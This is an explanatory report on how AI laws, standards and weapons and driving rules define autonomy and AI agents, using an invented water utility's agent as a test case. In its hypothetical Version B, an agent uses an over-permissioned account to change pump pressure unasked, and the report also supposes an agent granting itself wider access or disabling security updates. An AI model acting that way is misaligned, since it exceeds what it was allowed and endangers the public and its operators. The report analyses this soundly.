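# How laws define autonomy and critical infrastructure, and whether general-purpose AI agents fall outside the definitions

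## What a legal definition does, and the example agent used to test each one

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) use definitions to set who owes a duty. A legislature that wants the owners of important water works to report cyberattacks, or the makers of risky AI systems to test them before sale, must first define which water works count as important and which AI systems count as risky. The duty then applies to everyone who fits the definition and to no one else, however similar their situation, although other laws may still bind those left out.

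The wording also determines when a duty begins. If a law covers any water works that supplies more than 50,000 people, a company that supplies 49,000 is exempt. If that company takes over a neighbouring town's pipes and passes 50,000, it owes every duty in the law from that day, even though its old pumps and its staff have not changed.

*Defining the scope of AI regulations*, by the legal scholar Jonas Schuett (2019), lists four matters that a law's scope settles: what the law regulates, whom it binds, where it applies and from when. It also distinguishes the sentence that sets the scope ("this regulation applies to AI") from the definition on which that sentence depends ("AI means..."). A small change to the definition can bring a whole industry under the law, or release one, without any change to the scope sentence. Definitions can even affect which public authority has the power to enforce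 a rule, according to a handbook for people who draft and interpret laws by Aspen Digital, a technology policy programme.

A legal definition is over-inclusive if it covers cases that the law's purpose gives no reason to regulate, and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that the purpose calls for regulating. In *You Might Be a Robot*, Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley (2020) warn that California's definition of a social media "bot" is so broad that a person with a smartphone might count as one. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is* quotes an under-inclusive definition of humanoid and four-legged robots as machines that move on "2 or 4 articulated limbs", which excludes robots with six legs.

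The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, describes over-inclusion as a tax on developers whose products pose no serious danger, while under-inclusion leaves risky systems outside the rules meant for them. In *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, expects vague wording to leave companies unsure whether a rule covers them, so that some comply with rules that do not bind them and others break rules that do.

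Lawmakers usually define a legal category not by the danger itself but by something that tends to accompany it and is easier to check, such as the number of people a waterworks supplies. Lawyers call this a proxy. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, note that the law relies on proxies all the time and do not object to that alone. A proxy fails when it stops tracking the danger, which the Institute for Law & AI calls *The Governance Misspecification Problem*. US export controls in the 1990s, for instance, defined a supercomputer by how many operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial computers soon passed that threshold, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly.

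### Four things a definition can be tied to

The simplest choice is the **sector**. A rule that every supplier of drinking water must keep backup power binds a water company because of the business it is in, regardless of what equipment it uses or who made it. The duty starts when the company enters the business. Ball and Ramakrishnan want a related approach for the most advanced AI, in which duties fall on a developer because of what kind of organisation it is, for example because it spends more than a certain amount a year on AI research.

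Lawmakers can also base a definition on a product's **stated use**, meaning what the seller says it is for. A wristband sold for diagnosing heart disease has to meet the rules for medical devices, but its maker can often avoid those rules by selling much the same wristband as a fitness tracker. The duty falls first on the seller, before the sale, and whether it applies depends largely on the seller's own documents. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, relies heavily on stated use.

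A **capability** is what a thing can do, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Schuett's sample definition would cover any system that can sense and manipulate its physical surroundings. He criticizes it for covering both industrial robots and vending machines, which pose very different dangers.

**Conduct** is what someone or something does. A speed limit applies to every vehicle, and a driver breaks it only by going too fast. Casey and Lemley favour this approach wherever possible and advise lawmakers to "regulate verbs, not nouns", which avoids the argument over what counts as a robot. But nobody can establish a breach until someone has acted, so a ban on harmful conduct alone does little to make anyone test a system beforehand. To require testing, a legislature has to add a duty that applies earlier, and again decide whom that duty binds.

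Schuett assessed definitions based on technical method, application (close to what is here called stated use) and capability against the usual requirements for legal drafting. He judged capability definitions precise and likely to survive technical change, but both over-inclusive and under-inclusive when they stand alone. How precise they are depends on the capability. A machine either can or cannot move objects, but whether an AI system is good enough at breaking into computers to be dangerous is a matter of degree. The Institute for Law & AI regards such capabilities as much harder to measure than the computing power used to train a system. They generally can't be measured until training is over, which is late for a rule about how to train.

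Most real definitions combine elements. Joining them with "and" narrows the definition, while joining them with "or" widens it. Schuett's example of narrowing is a rule for systems that perform facial recognition, for the police, and by one particular technical method. A system has to meet all three conditions before the rule applies. An early draft of a Californian AI bill covered any model that passed either of two tests, while the final text covered only models that passed both.

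### What an AI agent is made of

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through several steps, using tools that can change things outside itself. The programmer Simon Willison more briefly defines one as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Neither definition has legal force. In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) compared definitions used by public bodies in several countries and found no binding legal definition in wide use. The European Commission, in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, also treats the term as colloquial. It says an agent must at least be able to process input from its surroundings and carry out actions that may affect them, and it considers the AI Act's general definitions of AI enough to cover agents.

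The AI developer Anthropic, in *Trustworthy agents in practice*, divides an agent into four parts. The model is the trained program that interprets text and chooses what to do next. The harness is the set of instructions and guardrails the model works within, such as a rule never to submit an expense claim without the user's approval. Tools are the services the agent can use, such as email, a calendar or a database. The environment is where the agent runs, along with the files, websites and systems it can reach from there.

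These parts work in a loop. Suppose a manager asks an agent for a summary of the week's repair requests. The model calls the ticket system for the list, reads it, notices that two entries lack a location, searches the maintenance records, reads the result and starts to write. Nobody scripted the search of the records. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), the defining feature of an agent is that a language model determines the actions, their order and their number while the work is under way. Two runs of the same agent on the same task can take different paths, so a provider cannot list beforehand everything its agent will do.

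How well an agent performs depends on more than the model. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, cites a test of programming tasks on which the language model GPT-3.5 scored 48.1%, and 95.1% once engineers put it in a loop that let it work in repeated steps. GPT-4, its stronger successor, scored less than 95.1% in a single attempt. Both models are old now, but the comparison supports Liu's conclusion that anyone who assesses an agent should assess the model together with its tools, memory, permissions and loop.

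Permissions are the part of an agent that matters most for infrastructure. A company sells a general-purpose agent for many kinds of work, and the customer fits it to a particular job by giving it instructions and, above all, accounts. The same model can do payroll work if it has a login to the payroll system, or run pumps if it has a login to the pump controls. So if "capabilities" means what the whole system can do, an agent's capabilities may change when an administrator changes its permissions.

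Cybersecurity agencies reason in much the same way. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, ties the level of risk an agent can introduce directly to its privileges, meaning what its accounts allow it to do. The agencies warn that organisations often grant privileges too broadly and sometimes review them only once, when the agent is set up. An agent's accounts also do not always limit what it can reach. If a list of permitted resources is incomplete or out of date, the agent may get into systems that nobody meant it to use.

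The legal consequences vary with the agent's access. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that three things determine which EU rules an agent triggers: the field in which it operates, the kind of outside action it takes, and whose rights that action affects. An agent that screens job applications falls into the AI Act's high-risk class, the most heavily regulated category the Act permits. An agent that summarises meeting notes faces little more than some transparency duties under the Act, though both can run on identical technology.

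### The water company and its agent

In this invented example, a mid-sized company supplies drinking water to a city and the surrounding villages. Its engineers work from a control room, where they set when each pump starts and stops and how much pressure it delivers. A wrong setting can burst a main or leave a district without water. The example does not specify a country, so each law can be applied as though the company operated where that law is in force.

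The example agent is a commercial general-purpose agent that an office might buy to write reports, sort email and fill in spreadsheets. Its provider is the company that developed it and puts it on the market under its own name. In practice, one firm may supply the model and another may build the agent around it, which can split the duties between them, but here a single firm has done both. The deployer is the organisation or person that uses the agent. The infrastructure operator is the body that runs the water works, whether or not it uses any AI. One organisation can hold more than one of these roles, as the water company sometimes does.

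In Version A, the company's managers knowingly assign the agent to run the pump schedules. They give it an account on the control system and tell it to keep the reservoirs full while pumping when electricity is cheapest. The provider never advertised the product for this work.

In Version B, the company buys the agent for office work, to summarise maintenance tickets, the short reports that staff file when something needs repair. Some months later, an administrator connects it to an engineer's account so that it can look up equipment records. The account can also change pump settings, and nobody thinks to remove that permission. One day a manager asks the agent to clear a backlog of tickets, including a complaint about low pressure. The agent finds the pump, raises its pressure setting and marks the ticket as resolved. It has finished the task in a way that no one at the company asked for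 or expected. The cybersecurity agencies describe a similar shortcut, in which an agent told to keep a system running might switch off its security updates to avoid restarts.

In Version C, an outsider runs the agent from somewhere else, and the company has not bought it. The agent enters the company's systems from the internet, much as AI agents entered the systems of real companies during tests in 2026, and reaches the pump controls. The outsider may have intended this, or may have given the agent some other task and lost track of it.

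| | Deployer | What the deployer wanted | How the agent reaches the pumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | The water company | Pump schedules | Through an account that managers gave it for that work |
| Version B | The water company | Summaries of tickets, then a cleared backlog | Through an engineer's account with more rights than the work needed |
| Version C | An outsider | Perhaps an attack, perhaps something unrelated | By breaking in from the internet |

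The provider, the product and the pumps are the same in all three versions, and the water company is always the infrastructure operator. The versions differ in who deploys the agent, what the deployer wants from it, and how the agent gets access. A definition may depend on any of these three facts or none.

Lawmakers have defined autonomous systems, critical infrastructure (the systems whose failure would seriously harm public safety, health or the economy) and the AI that runs such infrastructure. Do those definitions cover a general-purpose agent once it can operate the pumps? Where they do, who owes which duties, and when do those duties begin? Where they do not, would a definition based on behaviour or capability work better, and what else would it cover?

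## Autonomy in the general definitions of AI, and in the standard ISO/IEC 22989

Most general AI laws open with a definition of AI, and most of those definitions mention autonomy. In these laws, the word has a much broader meaning than in everyday speech, where an autonomous machine is one that runs itself.

The wording comes largely from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries that adopted a set of AI principles in 2019. Its members revised their definition of an AI system in 2023, and the new text appears in the OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Under this definition, an AI system is machine-based and has explicit or implicit objectives. It infers from its input what to produce, such as forecasts, text, recommendations or decisions, which can affect the physical or digital world.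 A separate sentence covers autonomy: "Different AI systems vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment." Adaptiveness means that a system can keep changing while in use, as voice recognition does when it adjusts to its owner.

The earlier text described AI systems as operating with varying levels of autonomy. In a note on the changes, the OECD explained that readers might think this meant a single system's autonomy rises and falls over time, when its members had meant only that some AI systems have more autonomy than others. The members also dropped the requirement that humans define the objectives, because a system such as ChatGPT acquires objectives in training that nobody explicitly programmed.

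Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act adopts most of this definition but keeps the older phrase "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". California's definition is even closer to the reading that the OECD wanted to avoid. It covers an engineered or machine-based system that "varies in its level of autonomy", which plainly refers to one system. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, refers to AI-based systems that infer results for a given goal with various levels of autonomy and adaptability.

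Taken literally, the Californian wording would exclude any system whose autonomy never changes, such as a spam filter that always works in the same way. A court is unlikely to read it that way, because the exclusion would serve no purpose. General-purpose agents would meet this part of the definition even on the literal reading, because a customer can make the same agent ask before every step at one time and let it run unattended at another.

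### How little autonomy the clause requires

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the definition in Article 3(1) of the AI Act into seven elements and treat autonomy as necessary. They rely on recital 12, in the Act's explanatory preamble, which equates autonomy with "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some ability to work without human intervention. The Commission concludes that this requirement excludes systems designed to work solely under full manual control. A program that needs a person to type in its input still meets the requirement if it then produces an output that nobody specified exactly.

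Elsewhere in the guidelines the Commission writes "some reasonable degree", without saying how much is reasonable, but the test is still only a minimum. If autonomy were scored from 0, for a system that a person operates entirely by hand, to 1, for a system that needs nobody, any score above 0, or above some small unstated number, would pass. A chatbot passes, and so do an agent that asks permission before every step and an agent that works all night with nobody watching. Since every agent passes, the clause cannot be used to distinguish one agent from another. Adaptiveness does not help either, because an AI system under Article 3(1) "may" have it and the Commission treats it as optional.

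Even the line between AI and ordinary software depends more on inference than on autonomy. A float switch in a reservoir starts a pump whenever the water drops below a mark, with no person involved. In the everyday sense, it is more independent than a chatbot. But it follows a rule that people wrote, and recital 12 excludes such systems from the definition. The table applies the guidelines to equipment that the water company might own.

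| Equipment | Some independence from people? | Infers how to produce its output? | AI system under Article 3(1)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control panel on which an engineer makes every change | No | No | No |
| Float switch that starts a pump | Yes, in the ordinary sense | No | No |
| Long-established scheduling program that learns to predict demand | Yes | To a limited extent | Probably not |
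| Office assistant that summarises tickets on request | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Example agent that asks before each change | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Example agent that changes settings unattended | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The company's office assistant could count as AI while the scheduling program that has run the pumps for years does not. The European Commission's guidelines exclude some systems that infer only in a narrow way, such as a satellite network that uses machine learning to predict traffic and share out bandwidth, with results similar to established methods. Software that predicts water demand and shares out pumping looks much the same. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission expects to update them as new uses arise. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what Article 3(1) means.

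Meeting the definition has few consequences by itself. The Commission expects the "vast majority" of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act, because the Act imposes duties through separate provisions on prohibited practices, high-risk systems, transparency and general-purpose models. South Korea's act similarly reserves its heavier duties for narrower classes such as "high-impact" AI.

The EU's rules for high-risk systems do depend on the degree of autonomy, because human oversight has to match it. Nannini and colleagues report that the draft European standard on risk management also makes autonomy part of the risk analysis. No such duty applies to an agent outside the high-risk class, however autonomous it is.

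A legislature can also attach a legal consequence to every system that meets the broad definition, as California did with AB 316, in force since January 2026. Under this law, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense*, an article for companies that deploy AI, says this defence was always legally questionable. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill noted that no statute had addressed the defence, which left the question to judges.

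If Version B's agent burst a water main in California, neither the provider nor the water company could avoid liability by arguing that the agent acted autonomously. An injured customer suing for negligence would still have to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused the damage. The broad definition does little harm in AB 316, because the law requires no testing or paperwork and only removes a defense.

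### The levels in ISO/IEC 22989

Statutes barely address degrees of autonomy, but a technical standard grades them. Organisations adopt standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) voluntarily, unless a law or contract requires them. That standard, ISO/IEC 22989 (*Information technology*, 2022), is a vocabulary for AI and contains no requirements.

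ISO/IEC 22989 distinguishes "automated" from "autonomous", although people often use the words interchangeably. A system is automated if it works without human intervention under specified conditions. It is autonomous only if it can change its own goal or "intended domain of use" without external intervention, control or oversight. A system that operates under some external constraint is heteronomous, the opposite of autonomous. A machine that runs for years without human intervention may therefore be highly automated but not autonomous.

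Clause 5.13 arranges systems in levels. The right-hand column below applies each of them to the water company.

| Level | Condition | At the water company |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No automation | The operator fully controls the system | An engineer sets every pump |
| 1. Assistance | The system assists an operator | The agent suggests settings |
| 2. Partial automation | Some sub-functions run by themselves, under outside control | The agent holds one district's pressure steady while an engineer runs the rest |
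| 3. Conditional automation | The system performs a specific task continuously, with someone ready to take over | The agent runs the schedule while an engineer stands by |
| 4. High automation | The system performs parts of its mission without outside intervention | The agent handles normal days alone and leaves burst mains to engineers |
| 5. Full automation | The system performs its whole mission without outside intervention | The agent handles everything, including burst mains |
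| Autonomy | The system can change its own domain of use or goals without outside intervention, control or oversight | The agent takes on the sewage works as well, or stops trying to keep the reservoirs full |

The lower levels resemble those that the car industry uses for automated driving. With a general-purpose agent, however, the customer can change the level. The water company could move the same agent from assistance to full automation in a minute by switching off the setting that makes it wait for approval. If a law bound the provider of any "level 4 system", whether the law applied would therefore depend on a choice that customers make after the sale.

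The middle levels also depend on the word "mission", and a general-purpose agent's mission is whatever it was last instructed to do. An agent that summarises a week of tickets without help has performed its entire mission, so it counts as fully automated. An agent that controls a city's water pressure and calls an engineer only when a main bursts is one level lower. The scale measures how much of a task the system does alone, not how much damage it can do.

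A draft companion standard, ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2023), uses "controller" to mean a human or any other external agent. An AI agent supervised by another AI program would therefore still be under external control.

Nannini and colleagues use "full autonomy" to mean level 5, full automation. They place systems that change their own domain or goals in "the domain of science fiction". If they are right, no product on the market is autonomous in the ISO sense, although every agent has some autonomy under the AI Act. A law that used the ISO definition to regulate autonomous agents would then not cover any current product.

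### Whether the agent in Version B changed its own domain

Version B, in which the agent used an engineer's account to raise a pump's pressure and close a ticket, makes that claim somewhat harder to defend.

One possible reading of the standard makes this an easy case. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) cites ISO's definition as an example of autonomy in the sense of missing human oversight. Nobody was watching the agent, so it would qualify. But in the standard's sentence the absence of oversight only qualifies the ability to modify a domain or goal, and that ability still has to be there. The draft on controllability also counts systems with no external control among the heteronomous ones, which is hard to square with the idea that an unsupervised system is automatically autonomous. (It is also hard to square with the definition of heteronomous in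 22989 itself, which requires some outside constraint.)

So the answer depends on who changed the domain, and there is a good case that people did. The administrator's mistake gave the agent access to the pumps, and a manager set the goal of a shorter backlog. The agent only chose a route to that goal, as agents do all the time. Its instructions and permissions were the same afterwards as before, so it is hard to name anything the agent modified. On this view, Version B shows full automation of a task whose limits were badly set.

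The opposite case rests on the word "intended". The provider had never advertised the product for running pumps, and the company had bought it for paperwork. The engineer's account gave the agent access, but that does not show that anyone intended the agent to run the pumps. The agent moved from paperwork to pumps during its run, without a prompt from anyone. The ISO definition also requires only a capability, so a system could meet it without ever having rewritten its configuration. The agent's goal arguably changed too, from closing tickets to repairing the faults described in them.

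A weakness of this second argument is that leaving a domain is different from modifying it. A lorry that goes off the road leaves the conditions its makers intended without changing them. If every departure counted as a modification, an ordinary program with excessive permissions that overwrote the wrong file would also be autonomous. The standard's wording therefore better fits the view that people accidentally changed the domain when they connected the account.

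That view is harder to hold if the example changes slightly. Suppose the agent has an administrator's account, which some companies would carelessly give it, and uses the account to grant itself access to the pumps. It has then extended its own reach with no person involved. People did give it the account, but they give every system something at the start. If that always counts as external control, no system can ever qualify for the top level.

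The top level can fairly be called "science fiction" only if the original grant of permissions counts as external control. If it does not, an agent that widens its own permissions could reach that level with respect to its domain. The standard does not specify how far back external control extends. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of definitions and benchmarks, also says that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, but it uses a different threshold, describing full autonomy as the ability to perform all tasks without oversight or control.

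### Official definitions of an AI agent

If "autonomy" cannot single out the systems that worry people, a legislature might define "agent" instead. ISO/IEC 22989 already defines an AI agent as an automated entity that senses and responds to its environment and acts to achieve its goals. The standard dates from July 2022, before companies sold agents built on language models. Its wording is loose enough that someone could argue it covers a device as simple as a float switch.

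The AI Act does not define an agent. Nannini and colleagues think the legislature left the term undefined deliberately, regulating AI systems by function so that it would not have to amend the Act whenever designers found a new way to build them. They argue that an agent still meets every element of the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1). They also report that the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions, describes agentic AI as systems that act with limited human interaction and pursue goals instead of isolated tasks.

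The OECD working paper *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (February 2026) collects existing definitions, identifies their most common features and maps these to the OECD's definition of an AI system. It also distinguishes individual AI agents from the wider notion of agentic AI. The same month, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, a French advisory body, published *Artificial Intelligence in the Agentic Age*, which describes the promise of agents as the delegation of a series of tasks.

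The 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines AI systems using the OECD's older phrase about varying levels of autonomy and has no separate category for agents. In January 2026, NIST's AI centre asked the public for information on the security of agents, which it described as systems that can plan and take autonomous actions that affect real-world systems. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from the same month, lists common features of agents, chiefly some independence in planning and acting over several steps towards a goal that the user sets.

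These descriptions overlap a good deal, and the example agent probably meets all of them as soon as the water company installs it to handle tickets. Its classification doesn't change when the administrator connects the engineer's account. None of the descriptions depends on what the agent can access, so they would put an agent that books meeting rooms in the same class as one that runs the pumps.

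None of these documents creates a legal duty. The OECD paper is a working paper meant to inform research and policy, NIST's request was a call for comments, and the NIST and Singapore frameworks are voluntary.

A voluntary definition can gain legal force later. The OECD's definition of an AI system was not binding until the EU and California wrote versions of it into law, and a future law on agents could borrow from the 2026 papers. Two companies can also make a definition binding between themselves by writing it into a contract.

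Courts can also hold developers and users of AI liable for negligence if their oversight or deployment falls below a reasonable standard of care, according to the California Legislature's analysis of AB 316. A judge deciding what care was reasonable in Version B might well consult official guidance, such as the cybersecurity agencies' warning against broad privileges. The engineer's account would then matter much more than whether the product met any definition of an agent.

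## Vehicles and weapons: autonomy defined by one task

Rules for cars and weapons define autonomy more narrowly than the general AI laws do. Each set of rules covers one activity, driving a vehicle or attacking a target, and defines autonomy by how much of that activity a person still performs. Neither definition covers an agent that sorts email.

### How SAE J3016 divides up driving

Most discussion of automated driving uses the vocabulary of J3016, a document from the engineering association SAE International. The newest edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), came out in September. Unlike ISO/IEC 22989, J3016 describes exactly what job the machine is doing.

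SAE International's *J3016* (2016) calls the job of driving the "dynamic driving task". The task covers steering, accelerating, braking, watching the road and reacting to whatever appears on it. It leaves out decisions about whether, when and where to travel, which *J3016* classes as strategic. When a passenger sends a robotaxi to the airport, the robotaxi does the driving but does not choose the destination.

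The levels then set out who does which part of the task while a particular feature is switched on.

| Level | What the feature does | Who watches the road | Who deals with a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sustained driving, though it may warn or brake in an emergency | The driver | The driver |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | The driver | The driver |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | The driver | The driver |
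| 3 | Drives under defined conditions | The system | A person, after an alert or an evident malfunction |
| 4 | Drives under defined conditions | The system | The system |
| 5 | Drives under all conditions in which humans can drive | The system | The system |

The last column covers the fallback, J3016's term for taking over the driving or bringing the car to a "minimal risk condition" if part of the system breaks or the car leaves the conditions its designers planned for. A minimal risk condition usually means the car has stopped somewhere safe. A level 3 car signals a person to step in, while a level 4 car must handle the fallback itself and so can travel empty.

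The "defined conditions" are the operational design domain, which covers the roads, weather, speeds, times of day and other circumstances in which the designers intend a feature to work. SAE International's *J3016* (2018) treats this domain separately from the level of automation. A shuttle that circles a car park at walking pace with nobody aboard can be level 4, while a car that steers and brakes on any motorway in the country, with its driver watching, is level 2.

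A level also describes a system's design, regardless of how people use it. A driver who reads a newspaper while adaptive cruise control holds the speed is still the driver, but is neglecting that role. J3016 covers only systems that perform the driving task on a sustained basis, so automatic emergency braking, which acts for a moment, does not count as driving automation.

### The United Kingdom's self-driving test

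J3016 is a vocabulary, and SAE International stresses that it is not a safety standard. A legislature using it has to add a safety standard, a decision-maker and someone to hold responsible. The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* adds all three without using J3016's numbered levels.

Under the Act, a vehicle passes the "self-driving test" if someone designed or adapted it intending that a feature would let it travel autonomously, and it can do so safely and legally. The assessment depends on the location and circumstances of the intended journey, so a car may pass for motorways but fail for city centres.

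A vehicle travels "autonomously" here only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. A level 2 car does not qualify, however well it steers, because its driver has to watch. The EU AI Act's definition of AI, by contrast, requires only some independence from people.

The UK Parliament defined "safely" as travelling to an "acceptably safe standard" and "legally" as travelling with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The Secretary of State, the minister in charge, decides what is acceptable and must consult a published statement of safety principles. According to *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, an article by the law firm SHMA, those principles must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

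A vehicle that passes the test can receive an authorisation, which identifies the feature that does the driving and whether it needs a "user-in-charge", a person on board who can take over for part of the journey. The authorisation also designates a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", that is responsible for keeping the vehicle up to the test. Under a separate part of the Act, the user-in-charge commits no offence through the way the vehicle drives while the feature is on, subject to some exceptions, and regulators can pursue the company instead. None of this took effect when the Act passed in May 2024, because ministers have to bring the test into force separately.

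### California removes one domain

In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) used its existing permit system for driverless cars to bar Waymo from one domain, the state's freeways, while leaving the rest of its permission in place. Waymo, a sister company of Google, operates driverless taxis. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). A widely shared video also showed a Waymo car trying to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

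On 11 November the DMV found that Waymo's driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" and added a freeway restriction to its permits. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restriction applies to both the commercial service and driverless testing permits, so Waymo could not continue the freeway trips as tests. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) describes the ban as temporary.

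Waymo's cars kept running on city streets, where a week later they were still giving more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026). The company said the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. Waymo also stopped its freeway rides outside California, where the California DMV has no authority. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the five areas that had freeway service, three of them in other states: Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

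The freeway restriction is much broader than the fault that prompted it. The cars had trouble with construction closures and a police roadblock, which most miles of freeway do not have. But a rule that barred the cars only from closures would have relied on them to recognise closures, which they had failed to do. Anyone can check on a map whether a road is a freeway. A domain is useful to a regulator when its boundary does not depend on the judgement of the system it restricts.

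### Weapons that select their own targets

The United States Department of Defense has defined autonomy in weapons since 2012, in Directive 3000.09. The current definition, from the 2023 edition, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, covers any weapon system that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". To engage a target is to attack it. The 2012 edition had "human operator", and Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that "human" had been removed. The change makes little difference because the directive defines an operator as a person, as Sari (2026) points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

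A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only single targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has already selected. A missile that steers itself towards an aircraft its pilot has picked out is semi-autonomous. The Israeli Harpy drone can be sent to an area without a particular target. It circles, detects radar signals, compares them with a stored library of enemy equipment and dives on a match. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the Harpy as arguably autonomous under the directive, although the drone dates from the early 1990s.

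The difference depends on who picks the target, not on how sophisticated the weapon is. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a commander sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. If the drones then search for the tanks one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the commander selected or are now choosing targets themselves. The directive's examples, such as a particular flotilla of ships, do not settle how narrowly an operator has to define a group.

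Under the Pentagon's directive, a weapon can still count as autonomous when a person supervises it. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the passage, which includes weapons whose operators can override them, as long as the weapon can attack without further input. Under British driving law, by contrast, a car is not travelling autonomously if a person is watching and ready to intervene. If the water company let its agent run the pumps while an engineer watched a screen with a stop button, the agent would be autonomous by the logic of the weapons directive but not by that of the driving law.

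Weapons classified as autonomous are not banned, but senior officials generally review them before development and again before deployment, with exceptions for some defensive uses. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) rejects the common belief that US policy requires a person "in the loop", meaning one who approves each attack. The directive instead calls for commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the circumstances.

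Earlier wording of the directive, preserved in a catalogue entry for the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, also excludes unarmed vehicles and autonomous systems for operations in cyberspace. That wording would not cover an agent that a military sent through the internet to wreck a city's pumps, as in a hostile form of Version C, although the general law of war would still apply to whoever sent it.

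In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Two U.S. Senate bills before Congress in 2026 offer their own definitions. S.4656 keeps "select and engage", while S.4697 covers weapons that can "identify, select, or engage" targets. Because of the "or", a weapon that finds its targets unaided would be autonomous under S.4697 even if a person ordered every shot.

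### What states agreed in Geneva

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, reported that there was still no agreed international definition of autonomous weapons.

A group of government experts, the GGE on LAWS, had spent years on the wording by December 2025. Its draft from that month, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), described a combination of weapons and technical components that can "identify, select, and engage" a target without an operator intervening in any of these tasks. A weapon still fit the description if an operator set only the parameters of a target, such as "tanks in this valley", or if someone could use it merely to destroy objects.

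The number of verbs in a definition can affect which weapons the rules cover. *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari's article for the Lieber Institute, a research centre at the US military academy, recounts that the group dropped "identify" in May 2025 and restored it that December. When "and" joins the verbs, a state could argue that a weapon falls outside the rules because a person did a small part of the identifying. Sari would return to "select and engage" and read "select" broadly enough to include identification. In Sari's account, selecting a target is a long process in which people and machines share the work. Officers decide which kinds of object count as targets, analysts build profiles of them, and the weapon may match what its sensors detect against a profile. Sari therefore thinks the useful question is which steps people complete before launch and which they leave to the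 machine.

The experts adopted their report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that nearly 130 countries backed it. In an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, the chair calls the result a "working characterization" and explains how the group understood it. The characterization depends on what a system is capable of doing. The group considered proposals based on a system's design purpose or primary function but did not adopt them. A weapon falls outside the characterization if the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined the group of targets, but it is covered if they name only a category and the weapon chooses targets within that category.

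That last understanding partly answers the puzzle of the scattered tanks. It leaves open how to classify weapons that can attack alone but whose operators are ordered not to let them. Just Security cites the Altius drone, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, although its maker's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator decides whether to attack. The drone is arguably not "capable" of attacking alone if its software blocks any attack without the operator's consent. But if only the operating instructions forbid such attacks, the drone is capable, and a change of orders would be enough to allow them.

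States met again in November to decide what to do with the text. On 21 November they agreed to start developing international rules and gave the experts two years, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026). They did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported that most states favoured a binding agreement, while countries with the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also names Israel as an opponent and calls the outcome watered down. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) makes the same point about the outcome.

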